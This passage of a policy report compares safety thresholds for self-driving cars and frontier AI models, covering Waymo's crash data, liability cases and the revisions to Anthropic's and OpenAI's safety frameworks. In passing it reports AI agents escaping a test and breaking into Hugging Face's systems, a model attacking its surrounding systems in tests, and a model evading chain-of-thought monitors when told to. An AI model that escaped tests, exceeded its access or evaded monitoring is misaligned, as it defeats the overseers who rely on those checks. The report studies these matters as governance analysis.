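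The case fits Vaughan's theory only partly. NASA had years of flights on which damaged seals held, whereas Boeing made its compromises before the aircraft carried passengers, and the first crash came less than two years after passenger service began. The closest parallel came between the two crashes. In December 2018, the FAA estimated that without a fix the fleet would suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

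A larger difficulty is that normalisation of deviance requires a norm to deviate from. NASA's designers had stated that gas should not damage the seals, whereas a frontier developer has only its own thresholds. Barkett and colleagues recognize this and argue that it makes matters worse, because conduct that an established standard would forbid becomes the standard. But that process differs from the one at NASA and is harder to detect.

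### The cases that did not end in disaster

Barkett and colleagues chose three cases that investigators had documented thoroughly, but all three were accidents, so the cases can't show how dangerous the four mechanisms are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 900 of 1,000 organizations show all four mechanisms and nine of those have a disaster, while one of the other 100 does. The rate is 1% in both groups, so the mechanisms make no difference. Yet a researcher who studied only the ten disasters would find the mechanisms in nine of them and might well conclude that the mechanisms were to blame. The Thiokol engineers made a similar mistake when they left out the flights with undamaged seals.

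Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that their cases show how the mechanisms work, not how often they lead to failure. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found signs of normalized deviance in all five industries it covered, including healthcare and rail. They take this as evidence that normalized deviance is a general feature of organizations under competitive pressure. It may be, but the more widespread it is, the less it helps predict which organizations will fail. A better test would compare organizations that faced similar pressure but had different results, such as airlines with good and bad safety records.

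Researchers have quit frontier developers and publicly warned about safety, and developers have revised their frameworks. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Barkett and colleagues write that departures and revisions like these are consistent with normalisation, but also with organizations learning under difficult conditions. They add that AI developers know far more about this kind of risk than NASA or Boeing did at a similar stage, but doubt that this knowledge is enough.

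Their most useful suggestion is a way to tell learning from drift. A developer that is learning should change its thresholds after new evidence about safety, and should sometimes make them stricter. If its standards are drifting, the changes should follow competitive events, such as a rival's release, and should mostly loosen them. Anyone can check this against the dates and wording of published frameworks. But one event can both provide evidence and add competitive pressure. When a rival releases a powerful model and nothing bad happens, a developer learns something about the danger and also faces more pressure to release its own.

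## Self-driving cars: a threshold still in dispute, 2009 to 2026

Google began testing self-driving cars on public roads in 2009. The project became Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. By June 2026, Waymo had logged 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. The cars use AI to interpret what their sensors detect and to decide when to steer and brake. No American regulator has said how rarely such a car must crash before it may carry passengers. Federal car standards, which grew out of Ralph Nader's campaign, cover equipment such as brakes and airbags and leave the driving to a licensed person.

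### Four rival thresholds

The simplest threshold is that a self-driving car should crash less often than the average human driver on the same roads. This is a fairly low bar because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Drinking was a factor in 41% of fatal crashes in the United States, according to *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organization RAND.

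In 2017 a German government ethics commission proposed a *positive risk balance*, under which the authorities should license automated driving only if it promised to do less harm than human driving. This threshold counts harm instead of crashes, so a car that had more minor crashes but caused fewer deaths could pass. Koopman and Wagner (2020) note in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* that people usually state the threshold as a lower death rate than that of comparable human-driven cars.

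The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires self-driving cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. The phrase comes from British traffic law, which treats driving below that standard as an offence. This threshold is stricter than the safety of the average driver, since a careful driver is sober and watches the road, but it is harder to measure. Nobody records how many miles careful people drive, so their crash rate cannot be calculated. In some of its research, Waymo compares its software with a hypothetical unimpaired, attentive driver, but it cannot calculate a crash rate for that driver either.

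UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, requires the developer to produce a *safety case*, a structured argument that the car is safe enough, with evidence for each claim. The standard sets no maximum crash rate, so the developer chooses its own target and must defend that choice. Two cars could therefore both meet the standard with quite different levels of risk.

An example with invented numbers shows how these thresholds differ. Suppose that average drivers have 100 injury crashes per 100 million miles, 15 of which injure pedestrians, and that careful drivers have 60.

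| | Injury crashes | Crashes that injure pedestrians | Safer than average | As safe as careful drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car A | 80 | 12 | Yes | No |
| Car B | 50 | 7 | Yes | Yes |
| Car C | 50 | 30 | Yes | Yes, on the total |

If the injuries are equally severe, all three cars have a positive risk balance. But car C injures twice as many pedestrians as average drivers do. UL 4600 would require the car's developer to address that, though the standard sets no numerical limit on pedestrian injuries.

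### Koopman's objections to a single average

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who led the drafting of UL 4600, has long warned about cars like car C. He and Michael Wagner argue that a risk target should account for who bears the risk and match the places and conditions the car will drive in. A national death rate does neither, because it combines city streets with rural highways and new cars with old ones. It also includes motorcyclists, who die about 20 times as often per mile as road users overall, so leaving them out lowers the rate a robotaxi has to beat.

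The average for human drivers also changes over time. American road deaths fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because of better vehicle design. A self-driving car that only matched human drivers when testing began could be worse than them by the time testing ended.

In later work with the law professor William Widen, Koopman also argued that a company should owe the same duty of care as the driver its software replaces. A person who runs a red light and hits someone cannot escape blame by pointing to years of good driving. This standard seems right for deciding who should pay after a crash, but it helps less in deciding whether to allow the cars at all. Any large fleet will sometimes break traffic rules, and a regulator that banned it for one violation might leave the roads to more dangerous human drivers.

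### The 275-million-mile calculation

Even if everyone agreed on the average driver as the threshold, a developer would struggle to show that its car met it. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock calculated how far a fleet would have to drive without a death to support a claim about deaths:

1. Let F be the chance of a death in any one mile. For American drivers in 2013, F was 1.09 in 100 million.
2. The chance of driving n miles without a death is (1 − F)^n.
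3. For 95% confidence, n must be large enough that a car as deadly as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of such a clean record.

Solving for n gives:

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − F) = 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years.

The 275 million miles are a minimum, because they assume that nobody dies. With one death, the same method requires about 435 million miles, and with two, about 578 million. Even then, the developer would have shown only that its car was no worse than human drivers. Showing that it is better takes much longer, especially for rare outcomes:

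| | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| Miles with none, to show the car is no worse | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Miles to show that a car 20% better really is better | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row is for a test with an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. If the car were only 5% better at avoiding deaths, the fleet would have to drive 215 billion miles.

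The calculation also assumes that neither the car nor its use changes during the test. Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, quotes the reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini on this point. Developers update their software often and move into new cities, and strictly, the count of test miles restarts with each change. Most updates probably alter the risk only slightly, so engineers can still learn something from the earlier miles, but deciding how much weight to give them takes judgement as well as statistics.

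### Deciding before there is proof

Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving before release could not prove self-driving cars safe, at least in terms of deaths and injuries. They recommended adding simulations and small pilot schemes, and writing regulations that officials would revise as evidence came in. According to RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), releasing cars early under a low safety threshold might help them improve faster and so save more lives, but a crash by an unready car could anger the public enough to stop the industry.

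In 2017 Kalra and David Groves compared releasing cars that were slightly safer than human drivers with waiting for nearly perfect ones. In most of their scenarios, early release saved more lives. Waymo cites this work to explain why it does not wait for perfection. Koopman and Wagner point out that the model assumes developers know exactly how safe a car is when they release it. A developer that believes its car is 10% safer than human drivers could be wrong, and deaths are too rare for it to discover the mistake quickly.

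They illustrate the uncertainty with an imaginary test programme of 100 million miles of recorded driving and ten billion miles of simulation based on those recordings. A hazard that occurs on average once in 100 million miles has a 37% chance of never appearing in the recordings. If there were 1,000 different hazards that rare, about 370 would be missing from the recordings, and a car would meet one of those 370 roughly every 270,000 miles. A fleet driving two million miles a week would meet about seven a week.

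Koopman and Wagner propose releasing a car once the developer has done as much testing as is practical, followed sound engineering standards and found good reason to expect that the car will be acceptably safe. The developer must then track near misses and fix their causes without waiting for deaths. This approach is realistic under uncertainty, but it depends heavily on the developer's honesty and safety culture, and the proposal gives regulators no firm test of either.

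### Waymo's crash record

Waymo publishes the most detailed comparison of driverless and human crash rates. Its figures to June 2026 cover Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta:

| Outcome | Human crashes per million miles | Waymo crashes per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | 82% |
| Airbag inflated in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | 82% |
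| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | 95% |

The human baseline comes from police reports on passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways, and is weighted towards the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most. The comparison counts crashes regardless of fault and includes injuries to people outside the Waymo. Human drivers would have had about 58 crashes with a serious injury or death over the same distance, while Waymo had about three, a gap too large for luck to plausibly explain.

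The main reason for caution is that Waymo did the analysis itself. However, it used crash reports that federal regulators require, published the data for others to check, and described its methods in peer-reviewed papers. Waymo also raised the injury-crash rate for human drivers because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%.

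Human drivers also have older cars on average, but this explains little of Waymo's advantage. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re found that Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars overall and 90% fewer than recent models driven by humans. Waymo's cars also sometimes drive empty, which leaves fewer people to injure, but its airbag figures, which do not depend on whether anyone is inside, show a similar reduction.

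Other differences are harder to remove. The baseline does not adjust for time of day, although people crash more often late at night. Analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) note that the cars drive only on roads mapped in advance, and the cities in the comparison get little snow. The results also vary by type of crash. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes.

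Waymo does not yet claim to reduce deaths, because it has driven too few miles to tell. Its total is close to 275 million miles, but that distance is enough only if there were no deaths. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. It would be unreasonable to blame Waymo for that crash, but a comparison that counts human drivers' fatal crashes regardless of fault must count this one too.

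Waymo also says these results do not establish what is safe enough. It uses its own safety case to decide that before each release, so its threshold remains a private one.

### Federal, Californian and British rules in late 2026

American car makers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards. Cooper and Levy explain in *Fast or Accurate?* (2022) that NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, must then collect evidence of defects and decide whether a recall is justified. In July 2026 the government was developing safety requirements for how self-driving vehicles behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

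NHTSA's more specific proposals concerned equipment. One would drop the requirement for a brake pedal in highly automated cars (Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles*). Another would drop the requirement for manual turn-signal controls and set specifications for optional cyan lamps that show when a car is driving itself (Land Line's *DOT clearing path for driverless vehicles*).

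Until such rules take effect, a car built without the usual controls needs an exemption. Amazon's Zoox received one in the summer of 2026. Bode (2026), in *Musk’s Robotaxis Under Investigation For Dodging Safety Standards*, reports that NHTSA was investigating whether Tesla had put its Cybercab into service in Austin without following the exemption process. A company therefore needs federal permission to leave out a brake pedal, but it can put a self-driving car with the usual controls on the road without any federal test of how well the car drives.

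California requires permits, and under rules that its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) completed in April 2026, a company must drive 50,000 miles at each stage of testing before moving to the next, according to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). By Kalra and Paddock's figures, even a car that crashed ten times as often as human drivers would have about a 39% chance of finishing 50,000 miles without a reportable crash. Because the mileage requirement can screen out only very bad cars, much depends on the safety case that companies must also submit. The DMV may ask outside experts to review it. Robotaxi companies must meet separate requirements from the state's utilities commission (Covington, 2026).

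Since July 2026, California police have been able to issue a "notice of noncompliance" when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. Koopman told ABC7 News (*Driverless cars can now get citations*) that a fine of a few hundred dollars would mean little to a big company. He thought keeping count of violations might be enough to motivate one, but that the important part was what happened next.

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo robotaxis entered a closed construction zone on a freeway near Burlingame. The next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic in San Francisco, and an officer swerved in front of it (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo had already recalled nearly 3,900 robotaxis in June over similar mistakes. On 11 November the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways as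 an "imminent hazard to public safety" (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). Waymo then suspended freeway rides in other states.

Waymo said the construction-zone incidents had caused no collisions or injuries. A threshold based on crash rates might have let the cars continue, but the DMV acted on a pattern of dangerous behaviour that Waymo had failed to correct. Waymo's crash record covers only surface streets, so the ban doesn't contradict it. To return, the company must show that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles, but the DMV has not announced what failure rate it would accept.

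Waymo updated its software in late 2025 to stop its cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the update had worked, because most of the violations it knew of had happened after it. Waymo said it had received no citations for such violations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

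Crashes involving Waymos in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company added cars, but its crash rate per mile fell (Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026)). Residents who see more crashes may reasonably think the cars are becoming more dangerous, even though each mile is safer.

Britain has chosen a threshold in law but has been slower to apply it. The 2024 act requires ministers to turn the careful-driver standard into a statement of safety principles. The government planned to allow small pilots of driverless taxis from spring 2026 and to bring the whole act into force in the second half of 2027. The act is clearer about responsibility than American law. While an authorized car is driving itself, the person in the driving seat cannot be prosecuted for how it drives, and the company that obtained the authorization must answer to the regulator. Under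 an earlier act, the insurer compensates victims and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

### Who answered for the crashes

American prosecutors, regulators and juries have had to assign responsibility case by case, with very different results:

| Crash | Criminal charges | Who paid | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, Tempe, 2018 | Against the safety driver | Uber, in a private settlement | Arizona suspended Uber's tests |
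| Cruise, San Francisco, 2023 | Against Cruise, over a false report | Cruise, in a settlement and fines | California suspended Cruise's driverless permits |
| Tesla, Key Largo, 2019 | None against Tesla | The driver settled, and a jury ordered Tesla to pay $243 million | No federal rule |

In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash, but the software kept changing how it classified her, and each time it lost track of where she was heading. Uber had turned off the Volvo's built-in emergency braking while its own software was driving, and relied instead on a safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who was looking at her phone.

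Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide the next year, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Federal accident investigators cited Uber's poor safety practices and Arizona's weak oversight as well as Vasquez's inattention. In this example of the problem of many hands, the only person convicted was an employee who had not designed the system. The investigators asked NHTSA to require safety assessments from companies testing self-driving cars, but the agency kept them voluntary. In 2021 it began requiring crash reports, which Waymo now uses in its published comparison.

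The crash that ended Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, happened in San Francisco in October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian, threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi and drove away. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the impact as a side collision and, as programmed, pulled the car over, dragging her about 20 feet.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented their safety. According to the department, Cruise had at first shown officials video that ended before the dragging. Lawyers hired by Cruise found that employees had tried to play the full video over a poor connection but had not pointed out what it showed. Cruise reportedly paid the woman between $8 million and $12 million. It also paid a $1.5 million civil penalty to NHTSA, admitted filing a false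 report to federal investigators, and paid a $500,000 criminal fine. The criminal case was about what Cruise had told the government, so it did not establish how safely a robotaxi must behave after a crash. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

The Tesla case involved Autopilot, a system that steers and controls speed while the driver remains responsible. In April 2019 George McGee was using it in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and reached for it. His car ran a stop sign and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame because he had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control.

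In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found that Autopilot had a defective design and that Tesla had failed to warn drivers adequately. It held McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. The jury valued the victims' losses at $129 million, which made Tesla's share about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company. Tesla said it would appeal. The jurors did not have to decide how often such a system may fail, and their verdict set no crash rate for other manufacturers to aim for.

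## Developers write, reach and revise their own thresholds, 2023 to 2026

Waymo sets its own safety threshold but can check the result against its crash record. Frontier AI developers had no such record for the disasters they feared most. On 19 September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied safeguards to what a model could do in tests so that the company could act before anyone was hurt.

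Anthropic modelled the policy on the biosafety levels for laboratories handling dangerous germs. It classified its existing models as AI Safety Level 2, or ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with a search engine or a textbook, or if it showed an early ability to act on its own. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI. Even this first version allowed the company to loosen the rules substantially in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI recklessly.

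OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed in December. It graded models from low to critical in four categories: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. OpenAI scored each model before and after adding safeguards. It could release a model only if the score after safeguards was medium or lower, and could continue developing it only if that score was high or lower.

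On 17 May 2024, Google DeepMind became the third developer to announce its own safety thresholds (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024, *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*). Its policy defined "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company added protections.

### The Seoul commitments

Four days later, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul hosted by Britain and South Korea. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. In it, the company had to state the point at which a severe risk would become intolerable and how it would stay below that point. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below the threshold.

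No government could enforce these promises, and each company chose its own threshold. The deadline still had an effect, as Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published frameworks in the first ten days of February 2025. Four more companies later joined the original 16, including Magic and NVIDIA. METR's list of twelve published frameworks includes those two and ten of the original signatories. IBM, Mistral and Samsung signed in Seoul but are not on the list.

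### What the companies copied

METR, under an earlier name, had helped Anthropic with its first policy, so it was a participant as well as an observer when it compared the frameworks. It found that they share an outline. A typical framework names dangerous capabilities, specifies when the company will test for them, and lists protections against misuse and against theft of the model's weights. It also specifies when the company would halt deployment or development, who is responsible, and how the company will update the policy.

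Some details also spread between companies. Google DeepMind planned to test its models after every sixfold increase in *effective compute*, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms, and after every three months of further tuning. The South Korean company Naver then planned to test every three months, or sooner if performance had increased sixfold. Anthropic had originally chosen a fourfold increase and OpenAI a twofold one. These intervals were largely guesses. When Anthropic revised its policy in 2024, it dropped a fixed safety margin between current models and its thresholds because the science of testing was too immature to determine how large the margin should be.

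The companies' thresholds measured different things. Magic, a start-up building coding models, planned to begin full tests for dangerous capabilities once a model scored above 50% on a public programming benchmark. Meta asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic scenario. Elon Musk's company xAI, in its 2025 framework, required a model to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted requests. A model with dangerous knowledge could meet xAI's requirement by refusing to share it, and a harmless model could exceed Magic's threshold. Outsiders therefore cannot rank these thresholds by strictness just by reading them.

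### Three companies' thresholds side by side

The three leading companies' texts are easier to compare. Anthropic has revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) four times since version 3.0 in February 2026, most recently with version 3.4 on 8 July. OpenAI was still applying version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) when it assessed its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026. The table gives Google DeepMind's wording from version 3.0, dated September 2025, although the company released version 3.1 in April 2026.

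| Danger | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | No threshold | **High:** removes obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. **Critical:** finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack given only a goal | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
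| Biological and chemical weapons | **CB-1:** significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage. **CB-2:** replaces the rare experts a well-funded team would need to develop new weapons of this kind | **High:** gives people with basic training meaningful help in making known threats. **Critical:** helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes one without human help | Helps groups with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
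| AI research | Could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or doubles the pace of AI progress | **High:** equals giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. **Critical:** fully automates AI research | Could replace any Google team that works on improving AI at similar cost, or has substantially sped up AI progress |

Anthropic and OpenAI agree most closely on biology, where both ask whether a model could help a person with basic technical training. They differ widely on AI research, where a model that worked like a good assistant engineer would reach OpenAI's High level but still be far below Anthropic's threshold. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that adding earlier thresholds that are easier to measure may be sensible.

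Anthropic has also found its AI-research threshold hard to define. Suppose that, before AI helped much with research, effective compute grew ninefold in a typical year. Doubling that pace would mean fitting two such years into one, for an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). Now suppose that growth would have slowed to threefold a year without AI's help, and AI tools bring it back to ninefold. The tools have doubled the pace relative to what it would have been, but the overall pace has not risen. Version 3.4 clarifies that this does not count, because Anthropic wants to detect AI progress feeding on itself and accelerating, which a constant pace does not show. The change makes the threshold harder to reach, and it also depends on an estimate of how fast research would have gone without AI, which nobody can observe.

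### Ability or added harm

A model can cross OpenAI's cyber threshold, which depends on ability, without crossing Google DeepMind's, which depends on added harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that criminals make 10,000 attacks a year on company networks and each success costs $5 million. A new model can run a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended network, which puts it at OpenAI's High level. Suppose another developer acts only if a model adds more than $1 billion of expected harm a year. The result then depends on the circumstances:

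| Circumstances | Success without the model | Success with it | Added harm per year | Above $1 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No similar model exists and there are no safeguards | 2% | 6% | $2 billion | Yes |
| A rival's model already raises success to 5% | 5% | 6% | $500 million | No |
| No similar model exists, but safeguards stop nine in ten attackers from using this one | 2% | 2.4% | $200 million | No |

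The model's ability is the same in every row. A developer that uses the harm trigger avoids spending effort on a model that would change little, but it has to predict what criminals and rivals will do and judge how well its own safeguards work.

The gap is smaller in practice because OpenAI considers harm later in the process. It can release a model that reaches High if it judges that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, so both developers might release the model in the third row. They would disagree more often in the second row, where one counts a rival's dangerous product as a reason for concern and the other treats it as part of the background risk.

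A fixed baseline reduces this problem because rivals' later releases cannot make a model look harmless by comparison. OpenAI's High threshold for biology compares a model with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold gives the best AI models of 2023 as an example of its baseline.

Under version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, from February 2025, a model reached the cyber threshold if it could cut the cost of a high-impact attack by a factor of ten or more. That spring the company reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early-warning level for this threshold, and in September it redefined the threshold in terms of added expected harm. Outsiders find the new version harder to check, but it is not necessarily looser, since cheaper attacks might do more or less damage than the limit allows.

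### When models reached the thresholds

Between May 2025 and September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI reported or assumed at least five times that a model had reached one of their thresholds:

| Model and threshold | What the policy required | Evidence | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, ASL-3 for weapons, May 2025 | ASL-3 safeguards, unless tests showed the model was far enough below the threshold | Testers with the model scored 63% on planning how to acquire a biological weapon, against 25% with only the internet | Released it with filters for weapons requests and tighter protection of its weights |
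| OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, High in biology, July 2025 | Adequate safeguards before release | No definitive proof that it could help a novice, so the rating was precautionary | Released it with monitoring of biology conversations |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, High in cyber, February 2026 | Adequate safeguards before release | No definitive proof, so the rating was again precautionary | Released it with monitoring, and with vetted access for advanced security work |
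| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Critical in cyber, September 2026 | Adequate safeguards during development as well as before release | It found unknown flaws in well-defended software and built working attacks | Delayed it, then released it with limits on advanced cyber use |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, CB-1, September 2026 | ASL-3 protections or better | Anthropic's own assessment, under a policy that fixes no tests in advance | Released it |

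The first three ratings were precautionary. Anthropic and OpenAI acted because they could not show that a model was below the threshold, much as the drug laws of 1938 and 1962 made manufacturers prove safety. This is probably the most useful practice the two companies share, because a developer that waited for proof of danger might have to wait for an attack. It also makes the ratings hard to interpret, because "cannot rule out" could describe a model barely below the threshold or well above it.

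Anthropic's CB-1 finding for Opus 5.5 changed little. CB-1 closely follows the threshold that led to the ASL-3 safeguards of 2025, but leaves out radiological and nuclear weapons and specifies weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. Anthropic had already promised to keep its ASL-3 protections, which include filters at least as robust as its first ones, rewards for people who find ways around the filters, and controls on which customers can be exempt.

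OpenAI had much stronger evidence for Astra. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating 25 days later. Astra scored 100% on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI suspected that the model had seen the answers in training. The company therefore built a new test from 20 serious, more recently published flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. Astra did much better on it than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had reported before. Experts then tried Astra on a well-defended browser and operating system. It built one attack that took control of a computer when the browser opened a file, and another that gave an ordinary user full control of the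 operating system.

The Critical level requires safeguards during development because a model this capable could do damage before release, even if no criminal uses it. OpenAI paused some training while it tightened security. When it released the model on 3 September, it limited advanced cyber features to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would also block some legitimate work by people defending their systems.

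OpenAI judged for itself that these safeguards were enough, but its evidence was mixed. In a set of attempts to trick the models into giving forbidden cyber help, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests and Astra refused 91.5%, leaving the remaining 8.5% for other safeguards to catch. In tests that tempted models to attack the surrounding computer systems instead of solving their task, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so 56% of the time and Astra never did. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling its chain of thought, the written reasoning that OpenAI's monitors read. Astra sometimes evaded those monitors when testers told it to, so monitoring had become less reliable while OpenAI was depending on it more.

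Two months later OpenAI gave the same Critical rating to GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit software flaws, and offered it only to vetted customers. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI said the model had helped develop working attacks on 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown. In 2023 OpenAI had said it would stop developing a model if its score remained critical after safeguards. The Critical level now determines who may use a model and under what controls.

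### OpenAI's clause about its rivals

OpenAI's version 2, published in April 2025, lets the company reduce its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

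The reasoning is that strict safeguards on one product achieve less when criminals can easily use another. AiNews' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* interpreted the clause as a sign of growing competitive pressure. The conditions provide some protection, especially the requirement to announce a change, which would let outsiders object. But the requirement to keep stronger safeguards than the rival sets a very low minimum if the rival has almost none. If the rival's safeguards stopped 10% of attackers, OpenAI could meet that condition by stopping 15%, even if it had previously stopped 95%.

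Much then depends on OpenAI's own judgement of the overall risk. It could reasonably conclude that most criminals would switch to the rival's model. A third company with a similar clause could then point to both of them. OpenAI did not invoke the clause in its posts on Astra's rating and release, and its safeguards became stricter.

In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, ailabwatch called version 2 clearly better than the first, partly because it covered models that might act against their developer's wishes inside the company. But the reviewer thought version 2 was not much of a commitment, because it did not say how confident OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked.

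OpenAI also dropped persuasion as a category because it did not meet the framework's definition of severe harm. The blogger thezvi rejected this argument in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, pointing out that the old Critical level described a model able to convince almost anyone to act on a belief that goes against their own interests. In May 2026, OpenAI listed a similar category, "harmful manipulation", in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document it wrote to meet new legal duties.

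### Anthropic withdraws its pledge to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2025) described a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 removed that commitment on 24 February 2026. The policy now separates plans Anthropic expects to carry out regardless of what other developers do from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow alone.

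Anthropic argued that the danger to society depends on what every developer does. If a careful company pauses while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace of development, and the careful company can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic conceded that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic still promises to delay a "highly capable" model, but only in two situations. If it has a significant lead, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained or until it loses that lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, it will wait until it matches them. The policy defines "highly capable" by the threshold for automated AI research, so a model could cross both weapons thresholds without triggering either promise.

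thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. One such decision could be whether to work for Anthropic. A personal defence of the change from within the company, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, answered that Anthropic had always been able to revise its policy. It had also warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones, though the author admitted that readers could easily have got the impression of a binding promise.

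The defence describes the policy's text correctly. From October 2024, the policy allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without comparable protection and so put the world at serious risk. But this only partly answers the criticism, because the exception applied once a rival had acted dangerously or was about to, and Anthropic removed the general rule before it claimed that any rival had done so. A pledge gives little protection against competitive pressure if a company drops it because it expects competition to become difficult.

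Version 3.0 also added requirements for Anthropic to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and to acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if it adds little to the risk rivals have already created. If the company goes ahead mainly because the added risk is low, the report must be approved by both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to oversee the company's public mission. Outside experts must review a report if it covers a highly capable model and its public version omits important information. The Trust can also request an outside review.

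Six weeks after removing the pledge, Anthropic still withheld Mythos Preview from general release, although no rule required it to. In an April update, the company said explicitly that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate. That freedom is useful if the company uses it, but outsiders can no longer predict when it will.

### Scores for twelve frameworks

The most detailed comparison of the frameworks came out two months before version 3.0. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria from established risk management, including practices from aviation and nuclear power. They gave supporting quotations and reasons for each of the 780 scores.

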